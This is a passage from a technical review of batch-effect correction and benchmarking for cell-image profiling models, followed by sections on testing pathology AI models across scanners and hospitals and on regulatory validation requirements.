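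The result is poor, but 5% probably overestimates what guessing would achieve. If a compound has only one partner with the same mechanism, a random ranking places that partner in the top 1% only 1% of the time. Such small groups are common because there are only about 2.6 compounds per mechanism on average. For compounds tested in several batches, more than half of the batch profiles also had to pass, which makes chance success even rarer. Repeating the test with shuffled mechanism labels would give a better baseline. The levels also aren't entirely comparable, since the unrestricted level averages more replicates into each profile, which reduces noise.

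Replicate retrieval worked better. With 301 compounds chosen for their strong effects, guessing would find the right one 0.33% of the time. Even the weakest models did about ten times better than that on the hardest test, which was matching a compound across well positions. This was harder than matching across laboratories, but the two effects may overlap. If a laboratory always used the same layout, every correct match in another position would come from a different laboratory. With 30,138 compounds, many of them with weak effects, performance was already very low across laboratories, and changing the well position did not make as clear a difference.

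CellProfiler was the best method for replicate retrieval in most settings, despite being much older than the neural networks. This result depends partly on the researchers' decision to compress every method's output to 64 numbers. CellProfiler produces many overlapping measurements, and compression helped it most. Without compression, the neural networks were more competitive and sometimes outperformed it.

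The best method also varied with the task. DINOv2, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, led in mechanism retrieval and beat the networks pretrained on microscope images in most settings. For finding genes with related functions, CellProfiler and CLOOME (a network trained on cell images and chemical structures) were best when any match was allowed. CLOOME lost its lead once matches from the same batch were excluded, so an unrestricted test would have favoured a model that performs less well on a new batch.

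### Clustering scores with shuffled labels

Some benchmarks score how well replicates cluster across the whole dataset instead of checking each query's neighbours. Arevalo and colleagues combined several of these clustering scores with measures of how well batches mix. Hayir and colleagues argue that clustering scores become unreliable when a dataset has more than 80,000 compounds and as few as two samples of each.

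They tested this by shuffling the compound labels three times while keeping the batches intact, which removes the link between label and biology. They then compared data corrected by scVI, a neural-network method, with data given only basic processing. The table shows the score for scVI minus the score for basic processing.

| Score | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.03 |
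| Batch mixing, average of four scores | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Biology, average of six scores | +0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Silhouette score for compounds | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Agreement between automatic groups and compounds (NMI) | +0.05 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

The silhouette score, which compares a sample's distance to its own group with its distance to other groups, supports the criticism most clearly. The gap between the two methods on this score was the same with real and shuffled labels, so it reflects the shape of the embedding and not the biology. The NMI gap almost disappeared with shuffled labels, as it should, although both methods still scored 0.22 or 0.23.

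The persistence of the overall gap is weaker evidence, because batch mixing makes up 40% of the overall score and depends mainly on batch labels, which the researchers had not shuffled. An overall score can favour a method that mixes batches well but recovers no more biology than other methods. Publishing the two parts separately would make this visible. The shuffling test is easy enough to run on any new score.

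### When two tests favour different models

Excluding the query's batch can change which model looks best. Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Same Encoder, Different Winner* by training three networks on different versions of the same cell images. One version was an ordinary crop showing a cell and its surroundings, and another blacked out everything except the cell.

Their within-study test used average precision to check whether replicates on other plates ranked above untreated wells. If a query's two replicates rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. Their cross-batch test took queries from a held-out batch and measured recovery of the same treatment among the ten nearest wells in other batches. The table shows the results for SubCell, a network pretrained on other microscope images.

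| Dataset | Within-study, full crop | Within-study, cell only | Cross-batch, full crop | Cross-batch, cell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (one cell type) | 0.787 | 0.330 | 0.676 | 0.409 |
| RxRx3-core | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.313 | 0.100 |
| JUMP | 0.285 | 0.252 | 0.170 | 0.140 |

On RxRx3-core, a set of images of cells with disabled genes, removing the cells' surroundings hardly affected the within-study score but cut the cross-batch score by two-thirds. The test also changed which model scored higher on full crops from RxRx1. Within the study, SubCell scored 0.787 and a network pretrained on photographs scored 0.756, but across batches SubCell scored 0.676 and the other network scored 0.742.

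Treis and colleagues interpret the surroundings as a batch-specific shortcut, but removing them also lowered the cross-batch score for every network on every dataset. A batch-specific shortcut shouldn't have helped on other batches, so the results don't fit this explanation well. The surroundings may contain useful biology, such as neighbouring cells or parts of the cell that the software cut off.

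The within-study test used wells from the training batches and compared replicates only with untreated cells. The cross-batch test used an unfamiliar batch and required the model to pick out one treatment among hundreds. Either the change of batch or the different task could explain why the scores differ. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

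They attribute the small effect of the surroundings in JUMP partly to its randomised layouts across ten laboratories and to training batches that mixed images from several of them. But RxRx1 also randomised well positions, and removing the surroundings had the study's largest effect there, so random positions alone can't explain JUMP's result. The use of many laboratories may have mattered more, but the datasets also differ in cell type and kind of treatment.

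## Correcting batch effects in cell-image features

A good layout keeps treatments from coinciding with particular plates or runs, but the runs still differ. Researchers therefore correct the data before comparing cells across runs. They usually start with the pixels, then adjust each plate, and finally align whole batches. Each correction assumes that something, such as untreated cells, should look the same in every batch. If that assumption is wrong, the correction removes biological differences along with technical ones, which researchers call over-correction.

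### Correcting uneven lighting

In *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), Serrano, Peters and colleagues place illumination correction right after the removal of images that are out of focus or contain debris. One common procedure, described in *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images*, is to average all the images from a plate, smooth the result, and divide each image by it. Averaging blurs out the individual cells and leaves the lighting pattern. If a corner receives 80% as much light as the centre, a cell with a true brightness of 50 reads 40 there, and dividing by 0.8 restores it to 50.

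Removing poor images can also discard real biological effects. Hayir and colleagues excluded wells in the lowest 5% by cell count. This removes failed wells but may also remove compounds that kill cells.

### Standardising each plate

After software has measured the cells, researchers put each plate's measurements on a common scale. A widely used version subtracts the median of the plate's control wells and divides by their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the controls from their own median:

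$$x'=\frac{x-\text{median}_{\text{controls}}}{\text{MAD}_{\text{controls}}}$$

Suppose five controls have values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The median is 10 and the MAD is 1, so a compound with a value of 14 gets a score of 4. On a plate with a lamp twice as bright, the median is 20, the MAD is 2 and the compound has a value of 28, which again gives a score of 4. Medians also resist outliers. If dust raised the last control from 12 to 40, the mean would jump from 10 to 15.6, but the median and the MAD would not change.

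Pycytominer, a standard program for this step, can use the controls or all the wells on the plate, according to *A Decade in a Systematic Review*. The choice matters when batches contain different treatments. Suppose the controls in batch 1 average 10 and a compound averages 14. The table shows what remains after subtracting different means.

| Wells in batch 1 | Mean subtracted | Controls afterwards | Compound afterwards |
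|---|---|---|---|
| Half controls, half compound | controls only (10) | 0 | 4 |
| Half controls, half compound | all wells (12) | −2 | 2 |
| Compound only | all wells (14) | – | 0 |

In the second row, the compound still differs from its own controls by 4, but it looks only half as strong when compared with controls from other batches, if those centre on zero. In the third row, its effect has vanished, and you couldn't detect the loss from the corrected numbers alone. Using all the wells is safer when every plate holds a large and varied set of treatments, as in RxRx1.

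Any error in the average of the control wells shifts every compound on the plate by the same amount. Serrano and colleagues recommend at least nine control wells. With nine, the error in the average is typically a third of the variation between single wells. An error of that size is small compared with the effect of a strong compound, but it could hide the effect of a weak one or make unrelated compounds from the same plate look slightly alike.

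Arevalo and colleagues judged other corrections against a baseline that combined plate standardisation with three more steps. They dropped features that barely varied, transformed each remaining feature so that its values roughly followed a bell curve, and removed features that largely duplicated others.

### Whitening

Standardisation treats each feature separately, but technical differences often move many features together. A stronger dye, for example, changes dozens of brightness and texture measurements at once. Whitening, also known as sphering, addresses this by using the controls to learn which combinations of features vary without any treatment. (Typical variation normalisation is a version of the same idea.) If $\mu$ is the mean of the control profiles and $C$ their covariance, each profile $z$ becomes

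$$z'=C^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

Afterwards, the controls vary equally in every direction, and their features are uncorrelated. Suppose the controls originally have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction, perhaps dye strength, and 0.5 along another. A compound that moves cells by 3 along the first and 1 along the second then has shifts of 1 and 2. The movement of 3 now counts for less than the movement of 1 because controls often vary that much along the first direction.

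A drug that dims the mitochondria may move cells in the same direction as a weak batch of dye, in which case whitening shrinks the drug's effect too. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the controls hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. A profile may have thousands of features, but 64 control wells can vary in at most 63 directions. The measured variance in every other direction is zero, and whitening would divide by zero there, so researchers have to compress the profiles first or add a small constant to the variances.

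CORAL, described earlier as a training penalty, also exists as a direct correction. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles* (2026) used it on JUMP data to match each laboratory to a reference laboratory:

$$\hat X_s=X_s\,C_s^{-1/2}C_t^{1/2}$$

Here $X_s$ holds the laboratory's embeddings, and $C_s$ and $C_t$ are the covariances of the controls at that laboratory and at the reference. The first factor whitens the embeddings and the second gives them the reference's pattern of variation. The formula matches the controls' covariances but not their means, so the embeddings also need centring. Without the correction, the embeddings mainly reflected which laboratory had produced them.

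### Does whitening help?

The evidence on whitening is mixed. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* cites a study in which whitening raised the share of compounds with reproducible replicates from 18–37% to 83–84%. Other studies have not consistently found such high figures, and the plate layout in the cited study may have inflated its results.

Whitening appears to have severely over-corrected JUMP data in *CellPainTR* (Caruzzo and Ye, 2025). It raised the average batch-mixing score from 0.69 to 0.72 but lowered a score for retrieving a compound's replicates from 0.58 to 0.23.

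Hayir and colleagues tested whitening separately from other processing and found that it usually made results worse, whereas scaling and compressing the features improved them. Whitening did more harm when the task was to match individual wells. It sometimes helped when the researchers first averaged several replicates, perhaps because averaging reduces the noise that whitening magnifies.

*Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* seems to contradict this, since every set of features it tested improved after MAD scaling and whitening. But the comparison was with raw features, so the scaling may account for much of the gain. Plate standardisation therefore has better support than whitening, and a laboratory should test whitening on its own replicates before adopting it.

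### Aligning batches through similar profiles

Controls can't reveal a batch effect that changes treated cells differently from untreated ones. Another group of methods, most of them developed for single-cell measurements of gene activity, also uses the treated wells. These methods match profiles from different batches that seem to represent the same biology and move them closer together.

The mutual nearest neighbours method (MNN) pairs a profile in batch 1 with one in batch 2 if each is among the other's closest matches in the opposite batch. It treats the difference between paired profiles as an estimate of the batch effect, averages these differences over nearby pairs, and subtracts the result. Requiring mutual matches gives some protection to treatments that occur in only one batch, because their closest match in the other batch will often have closer partners of its own, so no pair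 forms. If the batches share little biology, though, the pairs will link different treatments and the method will erase real differences.

Seurat's two versions also use mutual pairs but find them in a compressed space. The CCA version assumes that the batches contain similar populations, while the RPCA version tolerates larger differences and runs faster on large datasets.

Harmony works with groups of profiles instead of pairs. *Cell-vision fusion* outlines the procedure:

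1. Compress the profiles with principal component analysis.
2. Assign each profile partly to several clusters, favouring clusters that contain a mix of batches.
3. In each cluster, compare the centre of each batch's profiles with the centre of the whole cluster.
4. Move each profile by the average of its clusters' corrections, weighted by how strongly it belongs to each.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

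In simplified form, profile $i$ from batch $b$ belongs to cluster $k$ with weight

$$R_{ik}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)\left(\frac{E_{bk}}{O_{bk}}\right)^{\theta}$$

and its corrected value is

$$z_i'=z_i-\sum_k R_{ik}(\mu_{bk}-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cluster and $\mu_{bk}$ is the centre of batch $b$ within it. $O_{bk}$ is how much of the batch is in the cluster, and $E_{bk}$ is how much there would be if every batch were spread evenly. $\sigma$ controls how soft the clusters are, and $\theta$ controls how strongly the method favours mixing. Suppose a profile belongs 70% to one cluster and 30% to another, and its batch sits 2 units too high in the first and 1 unit too high in the second. Harmony lowers the profile by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 units.

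This lets the correction differ between, say, crowded round cells and sparse flat ones. Harmony can also over-correct. If batch 1 contains only compound X and batch 2 only a similar compound Y, the preference for mixed clusters makes Harmony more likely to group them together. If it does, the correction removes the difference between the compounds, even though a batch-mixing score would improve.

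### From Arevalo's comparison to BALANS

In 2024, Arevalo and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of these methods on cell images. They applied ten corrections, including ComBat, to JUMP profiles in five scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the easiest scenario, one laboratory had tested 302 compounds in 13 runs, with a median of 21 replicates per compound. All ten methods performed similarly, and ComBat and MNN mixed the runs slightly better than basic processing. When the data came from three laboratories, basic processing was no longer enough. Harmony and Seurat RPCA ranked among the top three methods in all five scenarios.

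Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling*, introduced a faster method called BALANS. It replaces each profile with a weighted average of similar profiles, and judges similarity by a different standard for each batch. The weight that profile $i$ gives to profile $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_{ij}^2}\right)$$

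where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the distance from $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $j$'s batch. Suppose this distance is 2 in the profile's own batch and 6 in another laboratory's. A profile at distance 3 in its own batch gets a weight of exp(−9/4) = 0.11, while one at distance 6 in the other batch gets exp(−36/36) = 0.37. The second profile is further away but counts for more, because it is close by the standards of its batch.

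Calculating every weight for hundreds of thousands of profiles would take too long, so BALANS calculates weights only for a sample. It chooses profiles from areas that earlier choices have not covered, and keeps only the largest weights. The table shows overall scores from 0 to 1 that combine measures of batch mixing and biology.

| Method | JUMP, 302 compounds | JUMP, over 80,000 compounds | BBBC036 | Time for the largest dataset |
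|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic processing | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.46 | – |
| Whitening | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | – |
| Harmony | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1 h 45 min |
| fastMNN | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – |
| Seurat RPCA | 0.53 | – | 0.47 | over 12 h |
| Seurat CCA | 0.56 | – | 0.47 | over 12 h |
| BALANS | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 56 min |

BALANS is clearly faster, but its lead in quality is less certain, even on the largest dataset, where that lead looks greatest. Almost all of its gain in biology over basic processing on that dataset came from one clustering score, NMI, which rose from 0.23 to 0.46. In the shuffling test described earlier, Hayir and colleagues found that basic processing scored about 0.22 on NMI even with random compound labels. NMI can also rise by chance when software divides the data into more groups, which averaging similar profiles might encourage. Repeating the shuffling test on BALANS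 would show how much of the gain is real. Ravi and colleagues also left out the two replicate-retrieval scores that Arevalo and colleagues had used, which would have measured the recovery of compounds more directly.

### Learning from replicates

The corrections described so far adjust features after a network or program has computed them. An alternative is to use a screen's repeated treatments to train the network to produce features that depend less on the batch.

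*Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* does this with a loss called PaCLR. It resembles the contrastive loss used in self-supervised pretraining, but the matching images are different images of the same treatment instead of two altered copies of one image. For image $i$ with embedding $t_i$ and a set $P(i)$ of images with the same treatment, the loss is

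$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(t_i,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\text{sim}(t_i,t_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator includes control images, from the same plates as the treated ones where possible. Suppose image $i$ shows drug X in laboratory 1, its match shows drug X in laboratory 2, and one of the other images in the sum is a control from laboratory 1. A network that relied on brightness differences between the laboratories would place image $i$ close to the control, which raises the loss. But matching images don't have to come from different batches, so some pairs still share a batch effect.

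The full method, MICON, adds a second task in which the network uses a compound's chemical structure to predict how it will change untreated cells. The researchers tested it on eight compounds with strong effects, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows how often a well's nearest neighbour had received the same compound, with no later correction to the features. SimCLR is ordinary contrastive training on the same images.

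| Laboratory of the test wells | Match must come from | CellProfiler | SimCLR | PaCLR alone | MICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in training | another batch | 36.6% | 37.8% | 56.6% | 62.2% |
| Included in training | another laboratory | 9.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 28.4% |
| Not included | another batch | 39.3% | 34.5% | – | 51.6% |
| Not included | another laboratory | 7.3% | 9.1% | – | 11.3% |

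Most of the improvement came from PaCLR, not from the chemical structures. MICON was still useful for comparing batches within an unfamiliar laboratory, but it did no better than chance at matching that laboratory's wells to wells from other laboratories. A later table in the paper gives 32.5% for MICON, apparently on the same test, probably because the table uses whitened features. If so, correction is still needed after training on replicates.

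MICON was also more accurate than CellProfiler at matching compounds that were not in its training data, though accuracy was low (4.9% against 3.5% across batches, and 2.2% against 1.7% across laboratories). SimCLR did worse than CellProfiler on both tests.

*Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Cross-Well Aligned Masked Learning via Siamese Network* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also pairs wells that received the same treatment, but its method, CWA-MSN, does not train on mismatched pairs. One network receives an image from the first well with 15% hidden, and a slowly updated copy of that network receives a complete image from the second. Each network compares its image with 1,024 learned reference points, and training brings the two sets of similarities into agreement.

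The researchers trained CWA-MSN on about 200,000 images and tested whether genes known to work together had similar or opposite embeddings in a different dataset. On CORUM, a database of protein complexes, the method recovered 38.6% of known relationships, compared with 28.1% when both images came from the same well and 10.7% for guessing. This is good evidence for pairing different wells. The advantage over CellProfiler, which recovered 36.1% on CORUM, was much smaller. CWA-MSN was barely ahead of it on a second database and slightly behind on two others. The test also measures relationships between genes, not whether a treatment looks the same in another batch.

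Pairing replicates can't remove anything that the replicates share. If a compound always occupies the same well position, both methods can use the position to match its images, so they depend on the varied layouts described in the previous section.

### Telling the model which laboratory produced the data

CellPainTR takes CellProfiler's measurements as input instead of images. Along with each profile, the network receives a source token, a learned list of numbers that identifies the laboratory. This lets it process the same measurement differently for different laboratories.

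Caruzzo and Ye trained the network in three stages. It first learned to predict hidden measurements from the others. It then learned to group profiles of the same compound within one laboratory, using a loss much like PaCLR's, and finally to group them across laboratories. The last stage raised the batch-mixing score from 0.68 to 0.76 but lowered the biology score from 0.49 to 0.45. On JUMP data held out from training, the final model scored 0.60 overall, compared with 0.56 for both Harmony and basic processing.

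The researchers also applied the model, without retraining, to an older dataset outside its training data. This dataset had no token of its own, so they used the token of the JUMP laboratory with the most similar experimental set-up. The older dataset shared only 275 measurements with the training data, and they filled in the rest with zeros.

| | Batch mixing | Biology | Overall | Replicate retrieval |
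|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic processing | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Harmony, fitted to the new data | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| CellPainTR, not retrained | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

About three-quarters of the overall gain came from better mixing. Retrieval, one component of the biology score, remained very poor, so CellPainTR is not yet reliable for finding similar compounds in an unfamiliar dataset. The missing measurements made this test especially hard for the model.

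### Simulating unfamiliar batches

*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (ABRA) prepares a network for batches it has never seen by simulating difficult ones. During training, each group of images comes from a single plate. For each channel inside the network, ABRA calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the group, then changes both:

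$$x'=(\sigma+\Delta\sigma)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+(\mu+\Delta\mu)$$

If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 9 lies two standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by 1 and the standard deviation by 0.5, the value becomes 6 + 2 × 2.5 = 11. The size of these changes is partly random, but in each step ABRA first adjusts their scale to increase the network's error. It then trains the network to classify both the original and the altered values correctly and to give similar predictions for the two. An added loss term pushes different treatments further apart, so that the simulated shifts are less likely to make them overlap.

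The researchers tested ABRA on new runs in both versions of RxRx1, with and without adaptive batch normalisation, which recalculates the network's averages from the new run.

| Method | RxRx1 | RxRx1-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 28.7% |
| ABRA | 74.6% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | 86.0% | 40.4% |
| Both | 87.0% | 39.3% |

The 10.9-point gain on WILDS overstates the benefit of simulating batches. Earlier researchers had reached 38.4% using ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. ABRA also used CutMix and beat that result by only 1.2 points. In a separate comparison, ABRA with only the standard classification loss reached 32.3%, so much of its remaining advantage depended on the added loss terms. Testing those terms without the simulated batches would show how much the simulation contributes.

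On the original RxRx1, adaptive batch normalisation, which uses images from the new run, added 15.7 points on its own, while ABRA, which uses simulated images, added 4.3.

### Correcting a batch that arrives later

Some of these methods suit a finished dataset better than a screen that is still growing.

| Method | What it needs from a new batch |
|---|---|
| Plate standardisation against controls | control wells on every plate |
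| Whitening | nothing if the laboratory reuses the old transformation; control wells to calculate a new one |
| CORAL | control wells |
| Harmony, MNN, fastMNN, Scanorama | all its profiles, and a new calculation over the whole dataset |
| BALANS | all its profiles and batch labels |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | a large, varied set of its images |
| CellPainTR | control wells for standardisation, and a suitable source token |
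| PaCLR, CWA-MSN, ABRA | only the images to be analysed |

Recalculating the whole dataset also changes the corrected profiles of older compounds, so a compound's closest matches may differ after each new batch. Reusing an old transformation keeps the older profiles fixed. But Arevalo and colleagues warn that methods that allow such reuse, including whitening and ComBat, may not correct data from an unfamiliar laboratory well.

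Adaptive batch normalisation also needs enough images from the new batch. In the ABRA experiments, its accuracy fell sharply and varied widely between repetitions when it received only eight images at a time, because so few images give poor estimates of the batch's averages. ABRA without adaptation gives the same prediction however many images are processed together, so it is safer for a handful of wells. A full plate provides enough images to make adaptation worthwhile.

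## Testing a model at a new hospital before relying on it

Before a hospital relies on a model, it needs to know how well the model works on that hospital's slides. Preserved-site cross-validation estimates only the average accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals, and accuracy can differ widely between them, as it did in Camelyon17-WILDS. A model can do worse at a new hospital because the images look different or because the patients differ, and the remedy depends on the cause.

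### The same slides on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 slides on five machines. Each slide came from a different breast cancer patient at one Stockholm hospital. Two machines were the same Hamamatsu model, two were Grundium models and one was a Philips. The researchers took embeddings from 13 pathology foundation models and a network pretrained on photographs. They trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and ER, PR and HER2 receptor status, then applied them to all five sets of scans.

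The AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, although grading tended to be worse on one Grundium machine. But the predicted probabilities for the same slides shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, though they matched closely between the two Hamamatsu machines. Carloni and colleagues had seen similar variation when predicting EGFR mutations.

AUROC can miss such a shift, as in the coeliac disease study described earlier. Suppose that on slides scanned with scanner A, a model gives three patients with cancer scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three without cancer scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. When the same slides are scanned with scanner B, the scores are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.35 for the patients with cancer, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for those without. The AUROC is 1 on both scanners, but a cut-off of 0.5 finds all three cancers on A and only one on B.

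To measure how often the scanners led to the same call, Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the average agreement between pairs of scanners, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 with Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for ER with CONCH-v1.5. If half of all calls are positive, a kappa of 0.85 means that a model's calls differ between two scanners on about 8% of slides, and a kappa of 0.4 means that they differ on 30%. HER2-positive tumours are much rarer than that, and if only 10% of calls are positive, a kappa of 0.4 means that the calls differ on about 11% of slides.

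The researchers compared the predicted probabilities from different scanners' images with one another, not with how often patients had each trait. The results therefore show that the probabilities differ between scanners, but they can't establish which are accurate. If the same patients get a higher average probability from one scanner's images than from another's, at most one of the two averages can match the actual rate of the trait in those patients.

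### Counting dividing cells on unfamiliar scanners

Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Software for this task has to find a few small objects in a large area, so researchers usually score it with

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of dividing cells found, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number missed. In Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, the average F1 was 0.683 for models trained on images from the test scanner and 0.325 for models trained on a single other scanner.

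That study used data from MIDOG, a series of contests on detecting dividing cells in unfamiliar images. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 contest. All 300 breast cancer cases came from the University Medical Center in Utrecht, and the organisers assigned them to scanners at random, so patients and staining should have been similar across scanners. The final test used 20 cases per scanner. The winning model scored 0.748 overall.

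| Test scanner | Use in training | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu NanoZoomer XR | images with labels | 0.793 |
| Leica Aperio GT 450 | images without labels | 0.728 |
| 3DHISTECH Panoramic 1000 | none | 0.781 |
| Hamamatsu NanoZoomer 2.0RS | none | 0.634 |

The winning model did almost as well on the unfamiliar 3DHISTECH scanner as on the most familiar one. Its highest and lowest scores were on scanners from the same manufacturer, so a familiar brand does not guarantee good performance. Eight of the 12 teams in the published comparison had their lowest score on the same scanner as the winner. But all the teams were tested on the same 20 cases from that scanner, and those may have been harder than the cases assigned to other scanners.

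### Telling a change in images from a change in patients

When hospitals differ in both images and patients, researchers can estimate each effect by varying the mix of diagnoses on its own. Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) did this in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, using 10,616 prostate biopsies from Radboud and the Karolinska Institute. They measured agreement with the recorded grade using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large grading errors more than small ones.

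With UNI as the foundation model, kappa was 0.888 when training and test data included both hospitals. It fell to 0.247 when the researchers trained on Radboud and tested on Karolinska. The drop was only slightly smaller when every grade was equally common at both hospitals. Performance fell only a little when they trained and tested within Radboud using very different mixes of grades in the two sets. Most of the loss therefore came from something other than the grade mix, probably differences in staining and scanning, though differences in how pathologists at the two hospitals assign grades could also have contributed.

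If varying the images in training narrows the gap, differences in image appearance probably caused part of it. *Mapping cell-to-tissue graphs across human placenta histology whole slide images* gives an example using *Happy*, a set of models for placenta slides. The researchers trained the models on slides from one of three institutes and tested them on slides from the other two. Without image augmentation, the AUROC for classifying cells fell from 0.972 to 0.690 at the unfamiliar institutes. With augmentation, which included stain variation, it fell from 0.969 to 0.841, so much of the original loss was probably due to image appearance. The model that only located nuclei lost little either way, so parts of the same system can differ in how well they transfer.

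A dataset from two hospitals tests transfer only if the model is trained on slides from one and tested on slides from the other. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used 621 slides of six skin tumour types from Valencia and Granada, which had different scanners. They measured how strongly each of eight foundation models' slide embeddings clustered by hospital, from 0 (overlapping clusters) to 1 (complete separation). KEEP scored 0.03 and PLIP 0.69. Models with stronger clustering tended to classify tumours less accurately, but with only eight models the trend could be due to chance. The cross-validation divided slides by tumour type, not by hospital, so the accuracies (up to 86.8%, with Virchow2) don't show how well a classifier trained in Valencia would work in Granada.

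A model can become less useful when the mix of patients changes, even if it handles every image as well as before. Suppose a model correctly calls 90% of patients with cancer positive (its sensitivity) and 90% of cancer-free patients negative (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at two hospitals.

| | Half have cancer | 10% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 450 | 90 |
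| Cancers missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 90% | 50% |

Correcting for stain or scanner differences would not change this result. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can change too, because one hospital may see smaller tumours or different kinds of specimen. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* describes a model for finding breast cancer in sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes to which a tumour is likely to spread. The model had an AUROC of 0.969 before transfer, but it performed worse on sentinel nodes in a new setting, and worse still on nodes from axillary dissections, operations that remove more of the armpit's lymph nodes. The researchers had to retrain it.

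A model's accuracy also depends on which part of the slide it analyses. Earlier MIDOG contests used only regions that an expert had chosen for their many dividing cells. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 contest, which added random regions and deliberately difficult ones containing dying cells, inflammation, ink or folds. It covered 12 types of human, dog and cat tumour. The best F1 was 0.740, but the false positive rate was about three times as high in the difficult regions as in the usual ones. The difficult regions are a worst case, but software that searches whole slides will encounter them.

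### Problems with products in use

These failures all involved research models. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing a prostate biopsy system, notes that external tests have been limited and often show reduced performance. A model can also transfer successfully. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021) tested Paige Prostate, a commercial system, at Yale and found strong accuracy. Although the title calls the assessment independent, some of the authors worked for the manufacturer.

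Hospitals should test the whole process from slide to report, because problems other than site differences can also cause errors. In April 2026, Roche began correcting its navify Digital Pathology software after two complaints that images could appear under the wrong specimen label. The US Food and Drug Administration attributed the fault to software design (*Class 2 Device Recall navify Digital Pathology software*, 2026). A test that gives a model image files directly would miss this kind of error.

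*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices of all kinds. Sixty of them had 182 recalls in total, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Most of the recalled products lacked clinical validation. The figures don't show how many recalls involved pathology or unfamiliar images.

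### What regulators and accreditors expect

FDA authorisation can depend on specific equipment. Hologic's Genius system uses AI to help screen cervical smears. The company compared it with manual review on 1,994 slides from four clinical sites, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, a summary of the FDA record. Hologic's instructions (2024) limit the algorithm to slides prepared on three named processors and stained with the company's own ThinPrep stain, and explicitly exclude a fourth processor, the ThinPrep 3000.

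Manufacturers can sometimes add compatible equipment after clearance. According to Innolitics, PathAI's slide viewer, AISight Dx, works with FDA-cleared scanners that PathAI has assessed under a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan sets out in advance which changes a company may make and how it must test them. Even if a viewer is cleared for use with a scanner, a diagnostic model may not work equally well on that scanner's images.

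The FDA doesn't require a prospective study at several hospitals for every device. The American Hospital Association points out that the common 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market, doesn't require prospective human testing. A hospital should therefore check how many sites a product's evidence covers and whether any of those sites used the same scanner and stain as it does.

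In the United States, much of the responsibility for local testing falls on laboratories. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits them, requires laboratory directors to ensure that new tests, including AI, are validated or verified before use on patients. CAP describes this requirement in *CAP Response to FDA Measuring and Evaluating AI Performance* (2025), its reply to an FDA request for advice on monitoring AI devices. Verification confirms a manufacturer's stated performance locally, while validation establishes the performance of a test that a laboratory developed or modified.

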